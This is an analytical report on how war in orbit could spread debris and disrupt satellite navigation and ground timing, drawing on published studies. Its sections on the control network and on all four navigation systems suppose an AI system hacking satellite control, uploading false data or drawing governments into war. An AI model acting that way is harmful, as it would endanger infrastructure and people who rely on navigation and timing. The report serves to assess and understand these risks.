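If a war broke up hundreds of satellites, most of those that the weapons missed would probably keep working at first, and fragments would then disable some of them over years or decades. The number disabled would depend largely on the altitude of the attacks. These estimates come from models, none of which exactly matches the satellites in orbit in 2026.

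### One strike among 65,000 satellites

*Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (Thiele and Boley, 2021) simulated a test like India's in 2019, at an altitude of 283 km. The simulation added 65,000 satellites, roughly the combined number that Starlink, OneWeb, Amazon and Guowang were then planning.

To create the fragments they used NASA's standard break-up model, which predicts how many pieces of each size a collision produces and how fast they fly apart. A computer then followed a sample of up to 5,000 fragments as drag brought them down. In each short interval dt, the chance that a fragment hits a satellite is

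p = nσv × dt

where n is the number of satellites per unit of volume around the fragment, σ the target area of one satellite and v the closing speed. Adding up these chances for every fragment until it comes down gives the expected number of hits, Λ. The chance of at least one hit is then

P = 1 − e^(−Λ)

Thiele and Boley also tried a simpler debris model, in which every fragment has the same cross-section per unit of mass (0.04 m²/kg) and most stay in orbit longer.

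| Fragment size | Chance of at least one hit, NASA's model | Chance of at least one hit, simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 10 cm | 2% | 5% |
| Larger than 5 cm | 5% | 17% |
| Larger than 1 cm | 28% | 94% |
| Larger than 3 mm | 92% | Almost 100% |

The 28% is probably too low, because the fragments in NASA's model came down sooner than the real Indian ones. The 94% is probably too high, because the simpler model matches the tracked pieces, which are large, and smaller pieces usually fall faster. Neither model accounts for satellites dodging, which would prevent many of the hits by fragments over 10 cm, or for the new debris that a hit would create.

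Thiele and Boley modelled 65,000 satellites of 10 m² each. There are far fewer satellites today, but many are much larger. Lewis lists a recent Starlink at 37 m². If all 11,177 Starlinks were that size, their total area would be about 410,000 m², compared with 650,000 m² in the model. The expected number of hits by fragments over 1 cm would drop from 0.33 to 0.21, and the chance of at least one hit from 28% to 19%.

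That figure is rough and may be too high, because older Starlinks are smaller and about half of the satellites in the model orbit below 400 km, closer to the break-up than most real ones. Orbital data centres could raise the risk. SpaceX gives the area of a Starmind satellite as 800 m², so one or two thousand of them would be as big a target as all the satellites in the model.

### From one strike to 250

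Expected hits add up across strikes, so 100 strikes like India's among the 65,000 satellites would produce about 33 hits by fragments over 1 cm under NASA's model, and about 280 under the simpler model. But wartime strikes would hit satellites at their operating altitudes, which are mostly above the 283 km of India's strike, so the fragments would stay up longer.

Anelí Bongers and José Torres, economists at the University of Málaga, modelled a whole war in 2023. According to Universe Today's *If There Were a War in Space*, they estimated that each destroyed satellite would add about 102,000 fragments larger than 1 cm. Their war destroys 250 satellites, which gives

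250 × 102,000 = 25.5 million fragments

or about 16 times as many as ESA estimates are in orbit now. Collisions then destroy all the remaining satellites within about 40 years.

Bongers and Torres's model combines simple collision physics with the choices of satellite operators. It starts with launches exactly replacing the satellites that fail or retire. They then add all the new fragments at once and calculate how the numbers of satellites and fragments change in the following years. The model assumes an average size for objects and does not track them individually.

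A rough calculation shows why so many fragments would be disastrous if they stayed in orbit. Suppose that they spread evenly between 500 and 1,000 km, a volume of about 3.2 × 10²⁰ cubic metres, and that none came down. At a closing speed of 10 km/s, a satellite with a target area of 10 m² would suffer

25.5 million × 10 × 10,000 / (3.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ hits per second

which is one every four years. Few satellites would survive for 40.

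So the result depends on how many fragments each strike produces and how long they last. In NASA's model, the number of fragments larger than L metres from a satellite of M kilograms is

N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^(−1.71)

For a 575 kg Starlink, that gives about 31,000 fragments larger than 1 cm. Destroying 250 Starlinks would produce 7.7 million, less than a third of the number in the war scenario. Other estimates are higher. Sorge and Henning (2024), in *Space Sustainability in the Context of Congested and Contested Space*, expect hundreds of thousands of fragments between 1 and 10 cm from a typical strike.

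How long the fragments stay in orbit matters even more. Bongers and Torres assume tests at high altitude, so they find that the effects of a test take 1,000 years to disappear. At the sinking rates given earlier, a 1 cm aluminium ball takes about 45 years to come down from 800 km but only a year or two from 550 km. Most Starlink satellites fly at around 550 km or lower, and Gopalan and Honnappa note that SpaceX is lowering many of them. A war fought only against Starlink could therefore make those orbits dangerous for several years, while 250 strikes at 800 km or above could come much closer to the outcome Bongers and Torres describe.

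### Would the losses spread?

Sorge and Henning work at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the American government on space. They expect later collisions with debris to destroy satellites slowly, and probably to destroy fewer than the weapons do in a major conflict. Even a large amount of debris fills very little of the space it passes through. The satellites in a constellation also fly at slightly different heights and move up and down by kilometres on each orbit, so most miss the densest part of a debris cloud. When Iridium 33 broke up in 2009, its operator lost no other satellite to the debris in the short term.

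They still expect severe damage in the long run, and think confining it to one country's satellites would be nearly impossible. They give no calculation for the slow spread, but it is consistent with Thiele and Boley's results from NASA's model, which show about one further hit for every three strikes. It is not consistent with the simpler model, which gives nearly three further hits per strike.

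The conference abstract *Kessler Syndrome* describes another simulation, which includes a large anti-satellite war in 2040. Debris and satellite losses grow faster after the war, but there is "still no chain reaction". The simulation covers 50 years, some of them before the war, so it could miss a cascade that took several decades to develop.

*On the Increased Risk of Kessler Syndrome by Anti-Satellite Tests* (Liang, Fanto and Signoracci, 2023) finds that anti-satellite missiles can "dramatically increase the probability of runaway debris growth". This can be true even though a war's fragments would not change the runaway threshold, because near the threshold a large number of fragments is much less likely than a small number to die out by chance. Countries at war would also want to replace lost satellites quickly, which would keep the number of intact objects high and give the fragments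 more to hit.

If a war pushed an orbit into the high-debris state of Gopalan and Honnappa's model, operators would have to cut launches more deeply to escape it if their satellites were normally good at dodging debris. In their example, launches must fall 15% below the tipping point if manoeuvres fail 10% of the time when there is little debris, but 39% below it if they fail only 0.5% of the time. Reliable satellites let operators launch more before the orbit tips, but the launch rate at which it recovers rises much less.

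### What if satellites stop dodging?

Satellites could also start colliding even if no missile hit one. If an AI system broke into operators' control networks, or a war destroyed the radars that track objects in orbit, satellites might stop avoiding one another.

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) measures this danger with its CRASH Clock, the expected time until a possible collision between two tracked objects in low orbit if all satellites stopped manoeuvring and nobody could control their orientation.

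For N satellites in a shell of volume V, the number of possible collisions per second is

N²σv / 2V

Dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Thiele and colleagues count a possible collision when two satellites pass within 10 metres of each other, so σ is π × 10², or about 300 m². A recent Starlink is about 29 metres long, so two passing that close could collide, though they might miss. For a satellite and a piece of debris, the limit is 5 metres.

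Take the busiest Starlink shell in June 2025, which was 30 km thick and held about 3,600 satellites. Its volume was 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cubic metres, and with a closing speed of 10 km/s the rate was

3,600² × 300 × 10,000 / (2 × 1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per second

or one possible collision every 11 days in that shell alone. The clock adds up the rates for all altitudes and all kinds of tracked object. Because the rate rises with the square of the number of satellites, the clock has fallen fast.

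The last value in the table is from Thiele and colleagues. The others are from *CRASH Clock*, a web page where the Outer Space Institute updates the figure. The right-hand column follows from the same exponential formula as before.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
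| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

These are chances for low orbit as a whole, not for each satellite.

The first version of the paper, in December 2025, put the clock at 121 days in 2018 and 2.8 days in 2025, according to Briefly's *Paper proposes a CRASH Clock for satellite collision risk*. News reports such as Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* repeated the 2.8-day figure. After feedback from other researchers, Thiele and colleagues revised the figures to 164 and 5.5 days. New launches have since brought the revised clock below 2.8 days.

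The result depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. If only approaches within 4.8 metres between satellites, or 2.4 metres between a satellite and debris, are counted, the clock for June 2025 rises from 5.5 to 23 days. The same change would raise the May 2026 value to about ten days. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who did not work on the paper, said in Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that "the exact number matters less than the trend".

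The clock also assumes that satellites are scattered at random, but operators space them out, and that spacing would take time to break down. When Thiele and colleagues checked the assumption by simulating the real orbits, the rate of close approaches was within a factor of two of the clock's. In one run, a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of a satellite in the first three hours. The clock leaves out untracked debris.

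Thiele and colleagues warn that the clock does not mark the start of a cascade. They compare a major collision to the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which polluted the coast of Alaska. Satellites could keep working afterwards, but at a higher risk of damage.

If every operator lost control for a month, the May 2026 figure implies about 12 possible collisions, or about three with the stricter distances. Either would mean far fewer break-ups than a war that destroyed 250 satellites. Drag would also remove many of the drifting satellites. Based on Lewis's figures for mass and area, a dead Starlink would come down from 500 km in about six months if solar activity was average. Satellites higher up would remain a hazard for much longer. Sorge and Henning expect satellites disabled by hacking to add debris more slowly than missile strikes would.

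An attack on Starlink alone could cause much of this danger. In June 2025, the clock stood at 5.5 days for all objects and about six days for collisions involving a Starlink. Other operators could still steer around Starlinks that had lost control, but those Starlinks could hit one another.

On the other hand, Starlink's satellites would not immediately stop avoiding collisions if its staff were cut off, because an automated system plans the manoeuvres. The satellites made 148,696 of these in the six months to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. The system still depends on data about where other objects are. In severe solar storms, estimates of satellites' positions can be wrong by several kilometres, which makes it hard to tell which way to move. A war that damaged the tracking network could have a similar effect, at a time when thousands of new fragments needed cataloguing.

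### Could debris stop rockets from leaving?

A rocket passing through low Earth orbit is much safer from debris than a satellite because it spends so little time there. Forethought assumes that most of the danger lies in a band 1,000 km deep. A rocket climbing at 2 km/s crosses that band in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays in it for years.

Forethought estimates that debris now causes about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square metre per second. For a rocket with a cross-section of 100 m², the expected number of fatal hits per launch is

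10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million launches. At 1,000 launches a year, debris would destroy one rocket every 2,000 years. The estimate assumes that an average satellite has a cross-section of only 1 m². Real satellites are mostly larger, which would make the danger per square metre, and so the risk to a rocket, lower still.

For a severe cascade, Forethought starts from a range of 100 to 1,000 times today's danger. It then adds pessimistic assumptions about the size of the fragments and the mass that future launches will put in orbit, and settles on 500,000 times. Each launch would then suffer 0.25 fatal hits on average and would get through with a probability of

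e^(−0.25) ≈ 78%

Operators would need about 1.28 launches for each successful one, so each success would cost about 28% more, not counting the lost cargo. Forethought therefore concludes that launches would probably remain possible even after a severe accidental cascade. But it warns that failed launches could add more debris, and that with only somewhat more debris than this, rockets would need shielding to get through at all.

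Satellites would fare far worse in the same conditions. Each square metre would take a fatal hit every 2.3 days on average, so a satellite with a cross-section of 10 m² would last less than six hours. A spacecraft that had to stop in low orbit to refuel would also be at serious risk. Low orbit could therefore become useless for satellites even if rockets could still cross it to reach higher orbits.

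Forethought is somewhat more worried about debris that someone releases deliberately than about an accidental cascade.

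## Could attacks in orbit stop satellite navigation and timing?

A war that made low orbit unusable would leave satellite navigation working. GPS and the other three global systems (Russia's GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou) have most of their satellites 19,000 to 24,000 km up, about ten times as high as the top of low orbit. To stop these systems, an attacker would have to target their satellites, their signals or the ground stations that control them.

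### Why a cascade in low orbit would not reach GPS

People often assume that a debris cascade would destroy GPS along with everything else in orbit. But a fragment from low orbit needs a great deal of extra speed to climb that high. For an object at distance r from the Earth's centre, on an orbit 2a long from end to end, the speed is

v = √(GM × (2/r − 1/a))

where GM measures the strength of the Earth's gravity and equals 398,600 km³/s². A satellite circling at 800 km moves at 7.5 km/s. A fragment starting there would need 9.4 km/s to reach 20,200 km, so the collision would have to add about 1.9 km/s, roughly seven times the boost that the highest pieces of Cosmos 1408 received. By NASA's break-up model, only about one trackable fragment in a thousand leaves a collision at 1.9 km/s or more, and most of those fly off in directions that do not take them so high.

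The few pieces of debris that arrived would have very few satellites to hit. The band between 19,000 and 24,000 km has nearly 40 times the volume of low orbit, and all of medium orbit holds only about a sixtieth as many working satellites as low orbit does.

Without air drag, the runaway threshold at that height is zero, so debris would eventually grow from any number of satellites. But it would grow extraordinarily slowly. Take 300 intact objects, a target area of 30 m², a closing speed of 4 km/s and 112 damaging fragments per break-up. With no drag, the doubling time is

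0.69V / (kσvN) = 0.69 × 4.9 × 10²² / (112 × 30 × 4,000 × 300) ≈ 8.4 × 10¹² seconds

or about 270,000 years.

Deliberately breaking up navigation satellites would add debris faster. If missiles destroyed 24 satellites of two tonnes each, NASA's formula gives about 1.9 million fragments larger than 1 cm. If these spread evenly through the band, they would hit each surviving satellite about once in 7,000 years. Real fragments would stay bunched near the height of the break-ups, so the risk could be ten or more times higher, especially at first. Sankaran (2014), in *Limits of the Chinese Antisatellite Threat to the United States*, notes that the US might have to move GPS satellites out of the way, which could reduce accuracy more than losing the satellites that were hit.

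### China's launch of May 2013

Most missiles cannot reach the navigation satellites. Grego (2012), in *Does a High-Altitude ASAT Test Make Sense?*, gives a rule of thumb that a missile can lift its payload to an altitude of about half its horizontal range. An intercontinental missile with a range of 12,000 km would reach about 6,000 km. A missile can lift a lighter payload higher, but Sankaran calculated that a Chinese intercontinental missile carrying only 250 kg would still fall short of the satellites, reaching about 15,000 km.

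On 13 May 2013 China launched a rocket from its Xichang space centre. The Chinese Academy of Sciences described a scientific flight that released barium powder at 10,000 km to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings. The Pentagon said the rocket had flown nearly to geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up.

Weeden (2014), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, tested the two accounts against public evidence. American officials had said that objects from the launch came down over the Indian Ocean. The Earth's rotation had shifted the landing point about 8,500 km west, so the rocket must have been in flight for roughly five hours. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that a flight peaking at 10,000 km would last two hours, while one peaking at 30,000 km would last 6.7 hours.

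Weeden also bought a satellite image from that April, which shows a mobile missile launcher on a new pad at Xichang. A large space rocket had launched from the main pad 12 days before the May flight, which left too little time to prepare another there. He concluded that China had probably tested the rocket for a new anti-satellite weapon, although he had no conclusive proof. China's account could also be true but incomplete, because the rocket could have released the barium on its way up.

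Sankaran was less alarmed. He pointed out that China had never said how high the rocket went, and he argued that no missile in its arsenal could reach GPS satellites. China could build a bigger missile, but building many would strain its finances. It could use space rockets instead, but these take time to fuel, and American satellites would see them during fueling, so the US could destroy them on the ground.

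Weeden has the better evidence about the launch, if the American account of where the objects fell is right. The two largely agree on the danger to GPS. Weeden thought GPS was "not very vulnerable" to such a weapon, because an attacker would need many launches and hits over many hours. A decade later, the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) still judged that China's weapons for these heights were probably experimental. It also cites an analysis by Wang Ting, who thought their most likely targets were American early-warning satellites over Asia.

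### Is GPS easier to attack now?

Some of the reassurance from those years is out of date. Sankaran relied partly on China's launch record from 2008 to 2012, when the shortest gap between its launches to orbits above low orbit was 15 days. China made 19 orbital launches of all kinds in 2011 and 68 in 2024. RNT Foundation's *GPS Likely Vulnerable to ASATs this Decade* (2021) excerpts an opinion article predicting that GPS would become vulnerable by the late 2020s.

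The layout of the constellation still protects it. GPS satellites fly in six orbital planes, which are tilted relative to one another, so Grego expected an attacker to need a separate weapon for each plane. The speed change needed to turn an orbit through an angle θ is

Δv = 2v × sin(θ/2)

Neighbouring GPS orbital planes are about 48° apart. The satellites travel at 3.9 km/s, so moving from one plane to the next requires a velocity change of about 3.2 km/s, more than most satellites can manage over their lifetimes. A missile would also need an hour or more to reach GPS orbit, compared with minutes for low orbit. Grego thought the longer climb would give American controllers time to move the satellites slightly, but an interceptor that can steer might follow them.

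An attacker could avoid the problem of timing by putting spacecraft in place long before they attack from orbit. China has already practised approaching other satellites and has experimented with refuelling in orbit. In *Seizing the Orbital High Ground*, Goswami (2026) interprets the refuelling experiments as a sign of long-term plans for manoeuvre in war. A spacecraft that can refuel can change orbit more often. But an attack on a whole constellation would take dozens of such spacecraft, and tracking networks would probably notice them gathering.

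A nuclear explosion would not be a quick way to disable GPS either. Sankaran suggests that one powerful explosion near the satellites' height might disable several of them. Grego expects it to destroy only one at a time, and the distances between the satellites support her view. About 31 satellites are spread over a sphere at that height, so each is typically some 10,000 km from its nearest neighbour, and the radiation's intensity falls with the square of the distance. The satellites also already have to withstand years in the Earth's natural radiation belts.

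### How service fades as satellites are lost

Losing a few satellites makes GPS less accurate before it makes GPS unavailable. The typical error in a receiver's position and time is

error = GDOP × error in each distance measurement

Geometric dilution of precision (GDOP) is low when the satellites are well spread out across the sky and high when they are bunched together. According to *GPS SPS Performance Analysis 2020*, an assessment of the civilian service, average GDOP worldwide was 1.78 that year, and a receiver could see an average of 10.3 GPS satellites.

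Sankaran simulated 72 hours of GPS over Taiwan and the nearby Chinese coast. He counted the service as degraded whenever geometric dilution of precision (GDOP), a measure of how much the satellites' positions magnify errors, rose above 6. With five well-chosen satellites removed, the service was degraded for five minutes. With six removed, the degradation lasted 95 minutes and recurred at the same time each day, so users could plan around it. He estimated that an attacker would have to destroy ten or more satellites to deny GPS to American forces for a sustained period.

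*How China Loses the Coming Space War* (Forden, 2008) considers a much larger attack. In the scenario, as Grego summarises it, the US loses 18 of its 30 satellites, which the attacker has chosen so that the remaining 12 give the worst possible service over Beijing. Even then, there would be only a few hours each day when the US had trouble using precision-guided weapons.

Both studies are about position, which takes four satellites. Timing would last much longer, since a fixed receiver needs only one. The difference is easy to estimate. If 10.3 satellites out of 31 are in view on average, each is in view about a third of the time. With n satellites left at random, the chance that at least one is in view is

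P = 1 − (2/3)ⁿ

and a similar sum gives the chance of seeing at least four.

| GPS satellites left | Chance of at least four in view | Chance of at least one in view |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 18 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 61% | 99% |
| 6 | 10% | 91% |
| 3 | None | 70% |

These figures assume that the satellites move independently. Real satellites keep their spacing, which is probably one reason Forden found shorter gaps with 12 satellites. But the difference between positioning and timing is large enough that this simplification doesn't change the conclusion. With six satellites left, a phone could rarely find its position from GPS alone, while a timing receiver on a mast would have a signal about nine tenths of the time, and its own clock could keep time through many of the gaps. However, a receiver with only one satellite in view has no second signal for comparison, so it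 may not detect an error in the one it receives.

The older studies also assumed that GPS was the only system available. The four global systems together now have over 100 satellites in medium orbit, and most new phones can use several systems. If GPS disappeared, a receiver that can use all four would still have more than 70 satellites available. An attacker would have to disable nearly nine tenths of the total to leave only 12 working. A receiver that only uses GPS has no such backup, and many older GPS-only receivers are built into equipment that people rarely replace.

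### What if the ground stations stop working?

The ground stations that correct the satellites' clocks also calculate their orbits. The *2020 SPS performance standard*, the US government's specification for civilian GPS, describes this process. Monitor stations around the world measure the signals and send the results to a master control station in Colorado. The master station predicts each satellite's orbit and clock error, and four large ground antennas upload the predictions to the satellites, which broadcast them to everyone. An alternate master station can take over if the first is out of action for long.

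If the uploads stop, the satellites keep transmitting, but their predictions get older and less accurate. The official *GPS Performance* page lists the limits that the US promises to meet. In normal operation, the error in a satellite's signal should stay within 7.8 metres for 95% of the time. After 14 days without an upload, the limit is 388 metres. Dividing by the speed of light turns these distances into time:

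7.8 / 300,000,000 ≈ 0.026 microseconds

388 / 300,000,000 ≈ 1.3 microseconds

The limit on error grows fiftyfold in two weeks, to slightly over a microsecond. A clock running fast or slow by one part in a trillion would drift about that far in that time. A receiver that combined several satellites would usually have a smaller error, because some of the satellites' errors would cancel out. These limits are promises rather than measurements. The 2019 assessment marked the 14-day limit as not applicable, presumably because no satellite had gone that long without an upload.

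The satellites could broadcast for much longer than two weeks. In 2014 the oldest ones in service could operate for six months without contact, but Geo Week News (2014) noted that their orbit and clock data would get worse during that time. Engineers designed the next type to keep full accuracy for up to 180 days by exchanging measurements with other satellites, according to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995). That was a design goal for satellites launched from the 1990s onwards, so it is weak evidence of how well today's mix of satellites would perform.

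### The Galileo outage of July 2019

Galileo's 2019 outage is the best evidence of what happens when ground control fails. The system lost its entire navigation and timing service for six days while its satellites were healthy. The outage began on 10 July, during an upgrade of the ground network, according to a European Parliament text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European GNSS Service Centre reported that the fault affected the calculation of time and orbit predictions. The fault reached both of Galileo's control centres, one in Italy and one in Germany. DLR, which runs the German centre, reported the disruption there (DLR, 2019).

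Hubert's *The July Galileo Outage* lists three problems that coincided, based on slides that Galileo staff showed at a conference: the backup system was unavailable, staff mishandled new equipment during the upgrade, and the clock system that defines Galileo's time developed a fault while in an unusual configuration. An independent inquiry also blamed mishandled and badly installed equipment, according to de Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’*.

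*Ephemeris quality during the Galileo outage*, by Daniel Estévez, compares the data Galileo satellites broadcast with precise measurements of their orbits and clocks. On 11 July, new orbit data came only every three hours, and the clock corrections did not seem to be updating at all. By the end of that day, some clocks were off by 8 nanoseconds. The satellites then repeated the same old data for days.

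A satellite clock that drifts by 8 nanoseconds a day would take about four months to be off by a microsecond. The orbit predictions became inaccurate much faster. Galileo normally replaces them as often as every ten minutes, and receivers are supposed to reject them after three or four hours. Researchers in Turin who used the old data got position errors of several hundred metres. A receiver that relied on Galileo therefore lost the time as well, even though the satellites' clocks were still nearly right.

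Recovery was slow because an error in a satellite's clock looks much like an error in its orbit. If a clock is 3 nanoseconds slow, the satellite appears to be about a metre farther away than it is. Engineers can separate the two errors only by tracking the satellite for a while, and after days without good data they had to start almost from scratch. The satellites began to broadcast new data on the evening of 16 July. The next day Estévez saw Galileo's system time jump from 40 nanoseconds on one side of the correct value to 20 on the other. By 18 July the system time was back to normal.

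Most users did not notice the Galileo outage. Receivers that could also use GPS or another system kept working, while those that relied on Galileo alone could not calculate a position, according to AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019). GPS would probably not have failed as quickly from the same kind of fault, because its satellites can operate for days between uploads. But more receivers depend on GPS alone, so a GPS failure of the same length would do more harm.

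### Why an AI system might prefer to attack the control network

An AI system at war could reproduce the effect of the Galileo fault by breaking into a constellation's control network. One intrusion could affect every satellite and still leave them usable by the attacker later, whereas missiles would have to hit them one by one. This is an inference, since nobody is publicly known to have taken over a navigation constellation.

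If an attacker only stopped the uploads, GPS would lose accuracy over days or weeks, giving controllers time to restore a station or move to the alternate one. Uploading false data would work faster. GPS has two defences against bad data. Satellites take themselves out of service when they detect certain internal faults, and controllers remove any other faulty satellite by hand, using the same ground network that the attacker would have entered.

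An accident in January 2016 showed that GPS satellites can broadcast bad data even when they are working properly. Multiple satellites sent the wrong offset between GPS time and UTC, the world's standard civil time, according to an earlier version of *GPS Performance*. The error came from ground software after operators retired an old satellite, and it lasted several hours even though the controllers wanted to fix it.

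Unlike the software fault, an intruder would face staff trying to stop it, and civilian projects also monitor GPS broadcasts. A sudden error in all the satellites would be obvious within minutes. But the engineers who repaired Galileo needed six days, even with working equipment and no enemy. Repairs could take much longer if an attacker had also disabled the backups.

### Could all four systems fail at once?

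Missiles are the least plausible way to disable all four global navigation systems, because an attacker would need to hit about 100 satellites, in many orbital planes, before anyone destroyed its launch sites. A hidden fleet of attacking spacecraft could disable them faster, but only a major space power could build one, and that power would probably lose its own navigation system in retaliation. Jammers in orbit could affect every receiver in a targeted area, according to SpaceNews' *America is at risk of high impact GPS jamming and spoofing* (2024), but covering the whole world would still take many jammers.

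Hacking all four control networks is more plausible for an AI system, though still hard. The four have different owners, software and staff. Suppose that an attacker has a 30% chance of breaking into each. If the chances were independent, the probability of succeeding against all four would be

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

The attempts would not be fully independent if one AI system made them all, because an AI able to break into the first network would be more likely to break into the others. At the extreme, it would break into either all four or none, and the probability of breaking into all four would be 30%. Having four networks therefore protects people less against one very capable attacker than against four separate accidents. The 30% is only an example, and nobody outside the operators knows how well protected these networks are.

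The four systems could also fail in a war between their owners. If the US and China attacked each other's navigation systems, and Russia and Europe joined in, no single attacker would have to defeat all four. These governments would not need weapons that can reach satellites at 20,000 km. They could bomb or sabotage the control stations on the ground, and the satellites' data would become outdated. AI systems might draw governments into such a war or exploit one that had already begun.

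An attacker might not need to disable all four systems, however. Equipment that receives only GPS would lose its signal if GPS went down, even if the European, Russian and Chinese satellites still worked.

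## What happens to clocks on the ground when satellite time is lost or wrong?

If ground clocks lose satellite time, the best stay within a microsecond of the correct time for months, while the cheapest do so for minutes. Wrong satellite time can do harm sooner, because a clock may adopt the error immediately without raising an alarm.

### How satellites steer a clock

A steered clock contains an oscillator, a satellite receiver and a circuit that compares the two. The oscillator is usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant rate, though more expensive models use rubidium atoms to hold the rate steady. As long as the satellite signal lasts, the circuit measures the gap between the oscillator's pulses and the receiver's, and a small processor speeds up or slows down the oscillator to close the gap. Lombardi reports that one such clock stayed within about 0.025 microseconds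 of NIST's time for more than 12 years.

If the signal disappears, the clock goes into holdover, keeping time with its own oscillator. Some clocks have software that has recorded the oscillator's usual drift and continues to correct for it. Without this software, the oscillator runs uncorrected as soon as the signal is lost.

### How fast the error grows

No oscillator runs at exactly the right rate. Its frequency offset is the fraction by which it runs fast or slow:

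y = (actual frequency − correct frequency) / correct frequency

The offset itself changes over months and years as the crystal and other parts change, which engineers call ageing. If D is the rate at which ageing changes y, the clock's error at time t after losing the signal is

error = x₀ + yt + ½Dt²

where x₀ is the error it started with.

If the clock starts with the correct time and does not age, the error is just yt. The table shows how long such a clock takes to drift by 1.5 microseconds, roughly the limit for many modern phone networks.

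| Frequency offset | Error after one day | Time to reach 1.5 microseconds | Clock that might drift this fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10⁹ | 86 microseconds | 25 minutes | Modest quartz |
| 1 part in 10¹⁰ | 8.6 microseconds | 4 hours | Rubidium that nothing has steered for a long time |
| 1 part in 10¹¹ | 0.86 microseconds | 42 hours | Very good quartz or rubidium, recently steered |
| 1 part in 10¹² | 0.086 microseconds | 17 days | A poor caesium clock |

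A wristwatch drifts far faster than any of these. Lombardi describes a radio-controlled watch that was off by 0.45 seconds after 20 hours without a correction. At that rate, it would drift by 1.5 microseconds in about a quarter of a second.

The starting error also matters. A clock that is already 1 microsecond fast when the signal stops, and keeps running fast, has only a third of the time shown in the table.

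Ageing adds little error at first, but its effect grows with the square of the elapsed time. A quartz oscillator with no initial offset that ages by one part in 10¹⁰ per day is wrong by 1.5 microseconds after 14 hours and by 6 microseconds after 28 hours. A rubidium clock that ages by one part in 10¹¹ per month takes ten days to reach the same 1.5-microsecond error, but is wrong by 13 microseconds after 30 days.

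### Quartz, rubidium and caesium clocks

Caverly (2011), in *GPS Critical Infrastructure*, listed how long the weakest clocks in each American industry could stay accurate enough for their jobs without GPS. Simple quartz oscillators lasted less than two hours, and some less than 15 minutes. Oscillators in a small heated case lasted about an hour if they were of medium quality and a day or more if they were very good. Newer equipment is not necessarily much better. Engels (2021), in *A growing dependence on (precise) time*, warned power companies that backup clocks at their own sites might last only 24 hours, depending on how much the companies spent.

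Lombardi gives measurements for a GPS-steered rubidium clock after someone disconnected its antenna. The clock stayed within 1 microsecond for about 73 hours, but by 110 hours it was off by about 5 microseconds. A constant frequency offset would have produced an error of only 1.5 microseconds by then, and steady ageing alone about 2.3. Something else, perhaps temperature, must have changed the clock's rate, so the error over the first three days is a poor predictor of later error.

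Results were worse in the 2007 New Mexico jamming trials with quartz and rubidium clocks that Carroll and Montgomery describe in *Global Positioning System Timing Criticality Assessment*. In every trial, the clocks were on course to drift outside the standard for a telephone network's main clocks, one part in 10¹¹, in less than an hour. This is possibly because a jammed receiver can give bad readings before it loses the signal, and the clock starts its holdover from those readings.

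Caesium clocks are much better. Lombardi puts their offset between one part in 10¹² and one part in 10¹⁴. One that NIST had carefully adjusted was still within 0.3 microseconds after eight months without correction. But caesium clocks are large and expensive and need a lot of maintenance, so few companies have many.

Any of these figures for quartz can be wrong if the temperature changes, because a crystal's frequency shifts slightly as it warms or cools. If the air conditioning fails and the heat shifts an oscillator's frequency by two parts in 10¹⁰, the clock will drift by 1.5 microseconds in about two hours. A power cut that stops the air conditioning can therefore shorten holdover even if batteries keep the clock running.

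Neglect has similar effects. If an antenna cable failed months ago and nobody responded to the alarm, the clock may be far off before a wider outage begins. Old software can also cause errors when satellites are working normally. *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (Dagle, 2016) reports that clocks with up-to-date software had few problems when timekeepers added a leap second in June 2015.

### Why wrong time can be worse than no time

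Equipment can usually detect a missing signal. It then raises an alarm and goes into holdover, which gives engineers hours or days to respond. If the signal is present but wrong, the circuit that normally keeps the clock accurate will steer it to the wrong time. A good oscillator protects against this only if something compares the signal with it and rejects sudden changes.

Satellites have accidentally sent wrong time or position data several times. *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016) reports that the atomic clock on one GPS satellite failed on New Year's Day 2004 and caused a major failure of GPS timing in the network of BT, Britain's largest phone company. In April 2014, every GLONASS satellite broadcast corrupt data for 11 hours. The best-documented case affecting clocks happened in January 2016, when GPS satellites broadcast a wrong UTC offset after operators retired the satellite that had failed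 in 2004.

### The GPS error of January 2016

GPS keeps its own time, which has no leap seconds. To convert it to UTC, a receiver applies the leap seconds and a small correction that the satellites broadcast:

correction = A₀ + A₁(t − t₀)

Here A₀ is the correction at a reference date t₀, and A₁ is the rate at which it changes.

In *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues compared the good and bad data. At midnight on 26 January, the true correction was about 0.002 microseconds. The faulty data had an A₀ of −13.7 microseconds and a reference date in May 2014. Over the 625 days since then, the rate term added back 0.7 microseconds. Receivers that used the rate term were therefore wrong by 13.0 microseconds, and receivers that ignored it were wrong by 13.7. Both figures appear in accounts of the error.

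According to Curry, the control software worked out the reference date from the oldest satellite on its list, the retired one, which operators had not removed. The software fell back to the beginning of GPS time, in January 1980, and multiplied a tiny rate by 36 years. With the rate that the satellites broadcast, this gives about 14.1 microseconds, which is close to 13.7. His simplified explanation is probably right about the cause but may leave out a step.

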